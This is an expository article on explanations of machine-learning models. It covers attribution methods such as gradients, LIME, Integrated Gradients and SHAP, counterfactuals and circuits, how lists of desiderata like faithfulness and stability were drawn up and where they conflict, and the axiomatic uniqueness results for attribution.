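# Desiderata for explanations of machine-learning models, and where they conflict

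## What is an explanation of a model, and what is a desideratum?

A machine-learning model is a function that takes an input and returns an output. It might return a credit score for a loan application, a label for an image, or a prediction of the next word in a passage of text. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, produces this function by adjusting its internal numbers, often billions of them, until the outputs fit the data. Reading those numbers rarely shows why an input led to an output, so researchers in interpretable machine learning try to show this with explanations. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines an explanation as the information that passes from the model to the user.

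The definition is wide enough to cover a list of numbers, a diagram, a sentence or, if the model is simple, the model itself, but it leaves open what makes one explanation better than another. The textbook chapter *Interpretability* calls its subject hard to define mathematically and gives informal definitions instead, such as how well a person can understand the cause of a decision, or how consistently they can predict the model's result. Many researchers have therefore worked from lists of desiderata, properties that an explanation should have. Two that matter from the start are faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, and input stability, which means that similar inputs get similar explanations. Papers also call input stability robustness, continuity or low sensitivity.

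No single property is enough to make an explanation good. For example, an "explanation" that only repeats the model's output is perfectly faithful but useless (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026, *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*).

### Attributions

An attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one output. For example, a model might compute the score f = 2a − b, where a is an applicant's income and b is their debts. For the input (3, 1), the score is 5.

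The simplest attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied it to deep image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). They started from a linear score, in which the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network's score is not linear, so they approximated it near the given image with a linear function whose weights are the gradient at that image. The gradient of f is (2, −1), so one more unit of a raises the score by 2 and one more unit of b lowers it by 1.

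*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which needs no gradient and so works on any model. LIME makes altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple model to the results, usually a linear one with few terms. It gives more weight to copies close to the original. For f, the fit is exact if the number of terms is not limited, but the answer still depends on how LIME alters the input. The answer is (2, −1) if the copies vary a and b freely, and (6, −1) if they only switch each feature between its actual value and zero.

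Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, compares the input with a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black image. For each feature, the method multiplies the gap between input and baseline by the average gradient along the straight line joining them:

attribution of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

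Here x is the input and x′ is the baseline. With the baseline (0, 0), feature a gets 3 × 2 = 6 and feature b gets 1 × (−1) = −1. The two add up to 5, the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. The requirement that attributions add up to this difference is called completeness, and it is one of the formal axioms for attribution.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces SHAP, which uses the Shapley value from game theory. SHAP adds the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected output, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order. With two features there are two orders. If a comes first, the score goes from 0 to 6 and then to 5; if b comes first, it goes from 0 to −1 and then to 5. In both orders a contributes 6 and b contributes −1, so SHAP also gives (6, −1).

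In practice, SHAP's baseline is usually a distribution of inputs. For a linear model with independent features, each attribution is then the weight times the feature's distance from its mean. If the average applicant had a = 1 and b = 1, SHAP would give (4, 0), which sums to the difference between this applicant's score of 5 and the average score of 1. The model and the applicant are the same as before, but the debts now get an attribution of zero because they equal the average.

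So (2, −1) and (6, −1) are both correct, as answers to different questions. The gradient describes how the score responds to a small change in the input. Integrated Gradients and SHAP divide the change in score from a baseline among the features, and they can give different results when the model is not linear. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with the function min(a, b), the smaller of two numbers, at the input (1, 3) with a zero baseline. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to a, while averaging over the orders in which features are added, as SHAP does, attributes half to each feature.

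### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who is denied a loan with an income of £30,000 and learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. The applicant does not need to know how the model works internally. If the person can actually make the change, researchers call it recourse.

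Suppose the lender in the small example approves scores of 6 or more. The applicant could raise a from 3 to 3.5, cut b from 1 to 0, or do a little of both. The nearest passing input by straight-line distance is (3.4, 0.8), but that distance treats a unit of income and a unit of debt as equally hard to change. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest that several varied counterfactuals may help a person more than the closest one alone.

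### Features, circuits and text descriptions

Another family of explanations describes the stages in which a neural network computes its output. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) writes the model as a pipeline x → h → y, from input through hidden representation to output. The hidden representation h consists of activations, long lists of numbers that the network produces along the way. An explanation should then help answer what information about x is present in h and how that information influences y.

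"Feature" has a second meaning here. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) defines features as interpretable building blocks of the network's computation, and circuits as the processes by which features interact to produce an output. Single neurons often respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts, so researchers train tools such as sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation as a combination of a few components from a large learned dictionary. Researchers dispute whether this rewriting is necessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the neurons in a language model's feed-forward layers are as sparse a basis as sparse-autoencoder features.

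Other work builds circuits from larger parts. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) define a circuit as the part of a model's computational graph responsible for some behaviour. They studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their circuit has 26 attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, some suppress attention to the repeated name, and some copy the remaining name.

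An explanation of this sort may describe a stand-in for the model. Ameisen and colleagues trace circuits in a "replacement model", in which more interpretable components replace part of the original. Their largest replacement for an 18-layer language model gave the same next token (a word or piece of a word) as the original on half of a varied set of prompts. For each prompt they study, they correct the errors so that the outputs match exactly. They warn that the mechanisms may still differ, and they test the mechanisms by perturbing features.

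The newest form of explanation is a plain-language description of an activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. One turns an activation into text, the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone, and the training rewards accurate rebuilding. An alternative is the activation oracle, which learns to answer questions about activations by training on examples whose answers researchers already know.

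Such text is easy to read but can be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their descriptions sometimes make false claims about the input, for instance naming a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) likewise describes activation explanations as sometimes incomplete or factually wrong. A fluent but false description is plausible, meaning that it convinces people, but not faithful.

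### Desideratum, axiom and measure

A desideratum is a property stated in words. An axiom turns it into a formal condition that a method either meets or fails, and a measure is a formula that scores how far an explanation has the property. Input stability can take all three forms:

- **Desideratum:** similar inputs should get similar explanations.
- **Axiom:** for every pair of inputs x and x′, the distance between their explanations is at most λ times the distance between x and x′, for some fixed λ.
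- **Measure:** the largest change in the explanation within a radius r of the input. The literature calls this "max-sensitivity", and it scores instability, so lower is better.

For f = 2a − b, the gradient explanation is the same for every input, so it meets the axiom for any λ and its instability score is zero. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives (2a, −b), which changes with the input. This explanation meets the axiom only if λ is at least 2, and its instability score within a radius of 0.1 is 0.2.

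The literature does not keep the three terms distinct. Sundararajan and colleagues describe axioms as "desirable characteristics". *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) states axioms but recommends using them as "soft" criteria, judged by the degree to which they are fulfilled, which makes them measures in the sense used here. Subhash and colleagues note that papers also use different names for the same property, such as robustness, stability or even fidelity.

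One desideratum can also have several measures. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues, 2024) lists two for faithfulness. Gradient matching takes the squared distance between the attribution and the gradient. Function matching multiplies each attribution by its feature value, sums the products and takes the squared difference between that sum and the output. The attribution (2, −1) has an error of zero on both measures. The attribution (6, −1) has errors of 16 and 144, even though its numbers add up exactly to the output, because both measures assume that the numbers are slopes and these are shares of the output.

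### Where conflicts begin

Because f = 2a − b is linear, its gradient is (2, −1) at every input. The gradient explanation is therefore both faithful (it matches the model's local behaviour exactly) and stable (it stays the same from one input to the next), with no trade-off between the two.

Adding a small ripple to the model can make its gradient explanation unstable. Suppose the score is 2a − b + 0.1 sin(100a), which never differs from the old score by more than 0.1. With b = 1, the slope in a is about 1.8 at a = 3, about 12 at a = 3.016 and about −8 at a = 2.984. Three applicants with these nearly identical inputs have scores between 4.9 and 5.04, but their gradient explanations differ even on whether more income helps. An explanation that stayed at (2, −1) would be stable and would summarize the broad trend well, but it would no longer match the gradient. Subhash and colleagues make the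 general point that a faithful explanation of a quickly changing function may have to change quickly too.

Günther and colleagues prove a related result. For a linear model, the gradient and one prediction determine the whole function. For models that may carry small ripples of this kind, the gradient at one input does not rule out any pattern of predictions on a finite random sample of other inputs. The gradient becomes informative again if its size and rate of change are limited.

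Tadesse and colleagues go further and state that faithfulness, robustness, smoothness and low complexity cannot all be at their maximum unless the gradient is constant. A constant gradient removes the conflict between faithfulness and input stability, but it does not guarantee all four properties. Tadesse and colleagues measure smoothness by how close the attributions of similar features are, and complexity by the total size of the attributions. If a and b count as similar features, the attribution (2, −1) is not smooth, and (0, 0) would be less complex.

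### Contradictions, trade-offs and clashes between users

Researchers use "conflict" for different situations that call for different remedies. One is a logical contradiction, where no method can meet two axioms at once for some class of models. For example, if an attribution must equal the gradient at every input and must also be the same at every input, then the gradient must be constant, so no method can meet both conditions on a nonlinear model. Researchers can resolve such a contradiction only by weakening a condition or restricting the class of models.

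In a trade-off of degree, an explanation can have some of each property. For example, the slopes in a for the two applicants were 12 and −8. We can choose their attributions to minimise the squared error against those slopes plus half the squared difference between the two attributions. This gives 7 and −3, which are less faithful than the gradient but more stable. As the weight on stability grows, both attributions approach 2. Tadesse and colleagues build their method on weighted sums of this kind and let the user set the weights. LIME minimises a similar sum, of unfaithfulness and complexity.

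Users' needs can conflict even where the properties are compatible. Subhash and colleagues contrast a loan applicant with a scientist who studies a model of protein interactions. The applicant needs a short list on which every item would change the decision. The scientist can rule out false leads and will read a longer list, but does not want to miss a real lead. In user studies that Tadesse and colleagues cite, people checking a model for regulatory compliance did better with faithful explanations, while people reasoning about "what if" cases did better with robust ones. Alignment auditors, who look for hidden or unintended goals in a model, may have different needs from any of these users.

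*A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) warns that a designer may be unable to meet every goal for every audience at once. Often the designer can give each audience its own explanation, and has to trade some goals off against others only when one explanation must serve every audience.

Some desiderata appear to conflict only because of flaws in a particular method. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) says that many desiderata cannot be achieved together in practice. It adds that counterfactuals could in theory satisfy most of them, but that particular algorithms lose some because of how they are designed. So if an experiment shows one method becoming less faithful as it becomes more stable, we can't conclude that every method must.

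## How were the lists of desiderata chosen?

A conflict between two desiderata matters only if both belong on the list. Researchers have drawn up lists from five sources: the designer's own judgement, research on how people explain things to each other, law, surveys of earlier papers, and users' answers to researchers' questions. Many lists use more than one source.

### The designer's judgement

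Researchers wrote such lists before most current explanation methods existed. William Swartout and Johanna Moore (1993) wrote one for expert systems, programs that reach conclusions by applying hand-written rules. They wanted explanations to have fidelity (accuracy about what the program does), understandability, and sufficiency (enough knowledge behind them to answer users' questions). They also asked for low construction overhead and efficiency, because an explanation component takes work to build and can slow the program down.

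Swartout and Moore had themselves built expert systems that explained their reasoning. Explanations that programmers wrote in advance, for instance, became wrong if somebody later changed the rules and forgot to update the text. Experience like this is good evidence about what goes wrong, at least in programs whose rules people can read. Fidelity is just as desirable when explaining a neural network, but it is much harder to check because the network has no written rules to compare with the explanation.

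When Lipton published *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* in 2016, many papers claimed that their models were interpretable, but few defined the term. Lipton considered whether everyone agreed on an unwritten definition or the term was ill-defined, and concluded from the literature that it was ill-defined.

Lipton found five motives for wanting interpretability among researchers: trust, causality, transferability to new situations, informativeness, and fair and ethical decisions. In each case, a model's score on test data doesn't measure something that matters when the model is used. In one of Lipton's examples, a model predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. Those patients did die less often in the data, because they had received more aggressive treatment. But if a hospital used the model to decide whom to treat first, patients with asthma would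 lose the treatment that had kept their risk low.

These five desiderata are reasons for wanting an explanation, and most are not properties an explanation could have. For example, nobody can score a set of attributions for transferability just by looking at it. The reasons are also vague. If trust means confidence that a model is accurate, a good enough test score provides it without an explanation. If trust means willingness to hand over control, it also matters which cases the model gets wrong and whether a person would have got them right. A designer who justifies a property by saying it builds trust therefore still has to say which kind of trust.

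Lipton also questioned the common intuition that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. A linear model with many features can be harder to understand than a compact network. Its weights can also be misleading. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

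### How people explain things to each other

Tim Miller (2019) complained that most researchers in explainable AI relied on their own intuition about what makes an explanation good, so he turned to philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. His survey of that research found that people usually ask why one thing happened rather than another. They expect a few causes selected from many, adapt explanations to the listener, and find causes more useful than probabilities.

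Kacper Sokol and Peter Flach drew on this kind of research for *Explainability Fact Sheets*, a checklist of 36 entries, 11 of them about usability. They connected four of the 11 to the maxims of Paul Grice, a philosopher who described how people cooperate in conversation. Grice's maxim that speakers should only assert what they have evidence for supports what Sokol and Flach call soundness, an explanation's truthfulness about the model. The maxim of saying no more than necessary supports parsimony. The maxims of relevance and clarity support fitting the explanation to the user and stating the conditions under which it holds.

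Chronology, another of the 11, shows the limits of this approach. Suppose an applicant has three loans, and the bank will lend again once the applicant has repaid any one of them. Sokol and Flach point out that people find the most recent loan a more natural reason than the others, so an explanation should name it. This is a finding about people, not about the model, which treats the three loans alike. An applicant who could more easily repay an older loan would be better off with an explanation that named that loan, even though it would seem less natural.

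Coherence, which means agreement with what the user already believes, raises a similar problem. Sokol and Flach observe that people more readily accept an explanation that fits their beliefs and tend to ignore information that does not. This is a good reason to want coherence if the aim is acceptance, but a reason for caution if the aim is to discover that a model is doing something unexpected. Sokol and Flach also list novelty, and say that designers have to balance it against coherence.

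Lipton notes that people may make decisions by one process and explain them by another, which is another reason to doubt using human explanations as the standard.

### Separating faithfulness from plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers were confusing faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, with plausibility, how convincing it is to people. They found that papers used many names for faithfulness, including fidelity, trustworthiness and descriptive accuracy, and that most did not say which of the two properties they were testing. This confusion can do harm. For example, a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but false account of how the model reached it, may rely on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

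Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that human judgement should play no part in tests of faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also ruled out testing faithfulness by how well people perform with the explanation's help. In their thought experiment, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking explanations, and their decisions would improve, even though every explanation would be false because the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

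One possible case like this shows that good user performance does not guarantee faithfulness, but not how often users perform well with unfaithful explanations in practice. It also shows that an unfaithful explanation can be useful, so a list of desiderata for decision support could reasonably differ from one for understanding the model.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argued against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation loses information by simplifying the model, so it must differ from the model on some inputs. Researchers can therefore nearly always find a counterexample to any method, and Jacovi and Goldberg thought publishing more counterexamples was unproductive. They asked for a graded measure, which might show that a method is faithful enough for one task, or for one region of inputs, but not for another.

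Sokol and Flach exempt models that serve as their own explanation from the soundness requirement, because the same algorithm produces the prediction and the explanation. But Jacovi and Goldberg regard "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs testing like any other. Their example is attention, the weights that a language model places on different words. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation until later studies cast doubt on their faithfulness.

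### Law and official principles

A court can derive requirements from the purpose of a legal right. In the EU Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people in the customer's position a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

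The company had given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had equal weight in it. The Vienna court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information was wrong. The information suggested that CK's credit standing was very good, while the actual assessment had treated her as not creditworthy. An expert appointed by the court thought CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to supply a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's, calculated by the same rule, so that CK could check the information.

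The EU Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data to produce the result. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. Neither a complex formula by itself nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough.

The court based its standard on the purpose of the explanation, which is to help people use their GDPR rights to express their view of an automated decision and contest it. They cannot do that properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. The words "actually applied" require faithfulness, and the rest of the standard requires brevity and clarity. This reasoning does not require similar applicants to get similar explanations. The court also accepted that other interests can limit what a person sees. According to MLex's *Individuals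 must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), a company that believes the information includes a trade secret must tell an authority or court, which then balances the interests.

The ruling gives the properties a clear justification, but only for people who want to contest a decision about themselves. It sets no numerical test of faithfulness or brevity, and it is not meant as guidance for scientists or engineers on what to look for in an explanation.

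The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four legally non-binding principles in 2021. The first three are that a system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs, that its intended users should be able to understand these explanations, and that the explanations should correctly reflect how the system works. The fourth, knowledge limits, is a requirement on the system more than on its explanations. It says that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it has enough confidence in its output.

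NIST released a draft of its principles in 2020 and invited public comments. The comments help to show that the principles are widely acceptable, but they do not test whether the principles help anyone. NIST also compared AI systems with people, and judged that people's explanations of their own decisions are largely unreliable. If so, designers who copy human explanations may copy their inaccuracy too.

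### Surveys of earlier papers

The longer lists come mostly from surveys. Sokol and Flach collected criteria that other authors had "proposed or implicitly used", including the criteria by which inventors of new methods had judged their own work. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, took twelve properties from conceptual papers about what makes an explanation good. They tried to cover as many of the published properties as possible, merged those that overlapped, and gave each a name beginning with "Co":

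- **Content:** correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity, contrastivity and covariate complexity (how complex the features in the explanation are, and how they interact).
- **Presentation:** compactness, composition and confidence.
- **User:** context, coherence and controllability.

Subhash and colleagues started with five years of papers from two large machine-learning conferences, then followed the papers' citations and searched for the key terms they had found. They kept only properties that a formula can describe, and sorted nearly all of them into four groups: robustness, faithfulness, compactness and homogeneity. Homogeneity means that explanations are equally good for different groups, for example equally faithful for women and men.

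The three surveys overlap a good deal, but the names do not match:

| What the explanation should do | *Explainability Fact Sheets* | Nauta and colleagues | Subhash and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be accurate about the model | soundness | correctness | faithfulness |
| Be similar for similar inputs | consistency | continuity | robustness |
| Be identical each time for the same input | stability | consistency | no separate entry |
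| Be short | parsimony | compactness | compactness |
| Fit what people already believe | coherence | coherence | rejected |

"Consistency" means input stability in one list and repeatability in another. "Completeness" has at least three meanings. Sokol and Flach use it for how well an explanation generalises beyond the case that produced it, while Nauta and colleagues use it for how much of the model's behaviour the explanation describes. It is also the name of the axiom that attributions add up to a difference in output. A count of the lists that include "completeness" would therefore combine different properties.

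The surveys also differ in what they include. Nauta and colleagues excluded fairness and privacy, while Subhash and colleagues included fairness through homogeneity. Nauta and colleagues also excluded running time and construction overhead because these do not directly affect the quality of an explanation, which rules out two of Swartout and Moore's five requirements. Subhash and colleagues kept only properties with formulas, which excluded those that researchers can measure only by studying people.

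The clearest disagreement is about plausibility. Nauta and colleagues kept it, under the name of coherence, and warned against confusing it with correctness. Subhash and colleagues argued that it should not count as a property. If an explanation looks implausible, either it is unfaithful to the model or it faithfully reveals a fault in the model. This argument is convincing for people who want to understand or check a model, but less so for someone who wants users to accept a system that is known to work well.

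### What a list inherits

A list drawn from surveys relies on the same reasons as its sources, including weak ones. Several lists may include the same property because of a single argument. Contrastivity, for example, is on Nauta and colleagues' list largely because of Miller's work, so its appearance there adds little independent support. Sources can also disagree about a property that ends up on the list. Nauta and colleagues include confidence, which covers information about how likely an explanation is to be true, but they cite Miller's objection that people have difficulty with probabilities.

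Later researchers use the list as a standard. *EXCODER* (2026), which presents a method for explaining time-series classifiers, adopts tests for several of the twelve properties. Nauta and colleagues define coherence as agreement with people's knowledge and beliefs, but *EXCODER* measures it without involving people, by checking whether different explanation methods agree with each other. Researchers also continue to produce new lists in the same way. *A Functionally-Grounded Benchmark Framework for XAI Methods* (2025) formally defines properties based on another systematic review and applies them to LIME and SHAP.

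Formal definitions make a property precise, but there are many to choose from. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, credit the survey by Subhash, Chen and colleagues with over 100 mathematical formulations, more than 23 of them for robustness alone. The survey itself gives no total. It has 80 numbered equations, 26 of them in the section on robustness, including eight that only measure how similar two explanations are, or how similar an explanation is to its input. The exact count depends on what qualifies as a separate formulation, but on any count a designer who has chosen "robustness" from a list still has to choose among many formulas. One formula takes the largest change in the explanation near an input, and another takes the average change. An explanation that jumps at a few isolated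 points does badly on the first and may do well on the second.

Few of these choices have been tested on people. Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers that introduced explanation methods at twelve major conferences between 2014 and 2020. One in five evaluated the method with users, and one in three relied only on anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that looked reasonable. The one-in-five figure describes papers about methods, though Nofshin and colleagues cite it as evidence that work on properties rarely involves users. Even in those papers, a successful user study shows that a whole method helped, without showing which property was responsible.

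### What would show that a property belongs?

One option is to ask users. Liao and colleagues (2022) asked crowd workers and experts which properties they wanted for different tasks. Nofshin and colleagues point out that this measures how helpful people think a property is, not whether it improves their performance. People may also want properties that mislead them, as the research on coherence suggests. Their answers are better evidence of what they will use and, if the researcher does not limit them to a ready-made list, of needs that designers have overlooked.

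A stronger test is to vary one property, hold the others as steady as possible, and measure how well people do a particular task. Nofshin and colleagues found very few such studies before their own, and the researchers in those studies had picked the property from earlier work or their knowledge of the field. Researchers can therefore use these experiments to remove weak entries from a list, but are less likely to find missing ones that way.

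Some entries, however, do not need an experiment. Faithfulness follows from the purpose of explaining a model, since an account that does not match the model explains something else. No user study could establish this, and Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiment shows that no user study could refute it either. Researchers want compactness, by contrast, because people have limited time and attention, which may not be true of everyone, such as a scientist who is willing to read a long list.

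Input stability is harder to classify because researchers justify it in two ways. Subhash and colleagues say that users often assume an explanation for one input also applies to similar inputs, and may make mistakes if it does not. An experiment could test this claim. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness are instead based on the assumption that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, a method that gives different explanations for similar inputs and outputs is unfaithful.

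The two justifications lead to different conclusions about whether stability and faithfulness can conflict. In the loan model with a small ripple, nearly identical applicants had very different gradients. If stability is desirable because users need it, the gradient is faithful to the model's local behaviour but unstable, and the designer has to choose between the two properties. If instability is a sign of unfaithfulness, the gradient has neither property, so there is no conflict.

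## What do the axioms for feature attribution guarantee?

Designers who work from a list of properties often test their methods by experiment, but the results can be hard to interpret. A researcher might randomly alter the pixels with the highest attributions and check that the model's score drops. Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out that the score may drop only because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data. They could not find a test that distinguished such artefacts from a misbehaving model or a bad attribution method, so they wrote down axioms and looked for a method that satisfies all of them.

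### The axioms of Integrated Gradients

The axioms concern a model f, an input x and a baseline x′:

- **Sensitivity:** if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. This is narrower than the general desideratum of the same name.
- **Dummy:** a feature that never affects the output gets zero. Sundararajan and colleagues call this the second part of sensitivity.
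- **Implementation invariance:** two models that give the same output for every input get the same attributions, however different their internal structure.
- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′).
- **Linearity:** if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- **Symmetry:** if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions.

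The plain gradient fails the sensitivity axiom. For example, the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. With baseline 0 and input x = 2, the output changes by 1, but the gradient at 2 is 0. Integrated Gradients averages the slope between the baseline and the input, which is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average, 0.5, by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1.

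Two older methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, also compare the input with a baseline, but they fail implementation invariance. They pass contributions back through the network one layer at a time, so the result can depend on how the network arranges its calculation. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows the same fault in Deep SHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks. Its example is the product of three features, each 1 in the input and 0 in the baseline. Deep SHAP gives (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) if the network multiplies the first two features first, and (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) if it starts with the last two. Both networks compute the same function, and because its features are interchangeable, both answers also violate symmetry.

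### Shapley values and uniqueness theorems

The Shapley value is a rule for sharing out the proceeds of a game. A game here is a function v that gives a value to every group S of players. If N is the set of all n players, player i's share is

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The last bracket is the value that player i adds by joining the group S. The fraction in front is the proportion of the n! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The formula therefore averages this added value over all orders, as SHAP does with features as players.

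Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only this rule meets four axioms. The shares add up to the value of the full group (efficiency, the counterpart of completeness), a player who never adds anything gets zero (dummy), interchangeable players get equal shares (symmetry), and the shares for a weighted sum of games are the same weighted sum of the shares for each game (linearity).

The proof starts with a game in which a group earns 1 if it contains every member of some team T, and 0 otherwise. Players outside T add nothing, so they get zero. The members of T are interchangeable and their shares must add up to 1, so each gets 1/|T|. Any game is a weighted sum of games like this, so linearity fixes the shares in every game.

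Anyone who accepts the four axioms for all games must therefore accept the Shapley value. The theorem does not show that the axioms are worth accepting. It also does not determine how to turn a model into a game, because the axioms are conditions on v. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) states them this way before introducing any model.

A uniqueness theorem can also fail because an axiom is missing. Lundberg and Lee justified SHAP with three properties: local accuracy (their name for completeness), missingness and consistency. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets zero attribution. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, that feature's attribution does not fall. They claimed that symmetry was redundant given the other conditions.

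Sundararajan and Najmi showed that Lundberg and Lee's three properties do not imply symmetry. Their counterexample can be illustrated again with the product of three features, each equal to 1 at the input and almost always 0 in the data. A method that adds the features in one fixed order has all three properties, but it gives nearly all the credit to the last feature added, while the Shapley value gives each feature a third. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (Van Batenburg, 2025) gives another counterexample and a full proof of SHAP's uniqueness result with symmetry restored as a fourth condition.

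### The gap in the argument for Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues argued in two steps that Integrated Gradients is unique. First, they claimed that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. A path method moves from the baseline to the input along some path and credits each feature with the change in output due to its own movement. Second, they claimed that Integrated Gradients, which uses the straight path, is the only path method that satisfies symmetry.

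For the first step they cited a theorem that Eric Friedman published in 2004 about sharing the cost of a project. In that setting, more demand never lowers the cost and nobody pays a negative share. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, pointed out that neither assumption holds for neural networks. A network's output can fall as a feature's value rises, so negative attributions must be allowed. Without the two assumptions, more methods meet the axioms than the theorem allows.

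The extra methods include some with paths that double back. Suppose the output is x₁ × x₂, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1). One path first raises x₁ to 2, which changes nothing because x₂ is still 0. It then raises x₂ to 1, which raises the output to 2, and finally lowers x₁ to 1, which lowers the output to 1. The attributions are −1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, which add up to 1, as completeness requires. But x₁ gets a negative attribution even though raising it never lowers the output when both features are zero or more. Integrated Gradients gives each feature 0.5.

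Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the first step by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no attribution be negative if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their input values. The only methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are weighted averages of path methods along which no feature reverses direction. Under some technical conditions, the result also covers networks with ReLU units. But the axioms don't single out one method, since this family includes both Integrated Gradients and the averaging over feature orders that SHAP uses.

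The second step also had a gap. Lerma and Lucas noticed in 2021 that the symmetry axiom applies only when two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. A method can therefore satisfy the axiom by following the straight path in those cases and a curved one in all others. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) closed this gap by adding affine scale invariance, which requires attributions to stay the same if a feature changes units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Among methods that use a single path without doubling back, only Integrated Gradients satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance.

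Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also proved results that do not assume a single path. One uses proportionality, which requires attributions to be proportional to the features' values when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. For example, (x₁ + x₂)³ equals 216 at (5, 1). Integrated Gradients divides this into 180 and 36, in the ratio 5 to 1, while averaging over orders gives 170 and 46. Sundararajan and Najmi had already proposed a uniqueness theorem with proportionality, but it had the same gap as the original and needed the same repair.

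These axioms are harder to defend than completeness or dummy. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality seems at first more sensible for dividing returns among investors than for explaining a model. They doubt that any one attribution method is best, and treat the less common axioms as a guide to when Integrated Gradients is a good choice.

### What the axioms leave open

Even a correct uniqueness theorem applies only after someone has chosen a baseline or a game. For Shapley values with features as the players, this means defining v(S). It should be the model's output when only the features in S are known, but most models need a value for every feature. There are at least three ways to fill in the missing values. Baseline Shapley takes them from a fixed baseline. Interventional Shapley values average over the data, ignoring any connection between the missing features and the known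 ones. Conditional Shapley values average only over the cases that match the known features.

The choice matters even for a simple model. Let f = x₁, and suppose x₁ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and x₂ always equals x₁ in the data. The input is (1, 1).

| Way of filling in missing features | v(neither) | v(x₁ only) | v(x₂ only) | v(both) | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) |
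| Interventional | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | (0.5, 0) |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (0.25, 0.25) |

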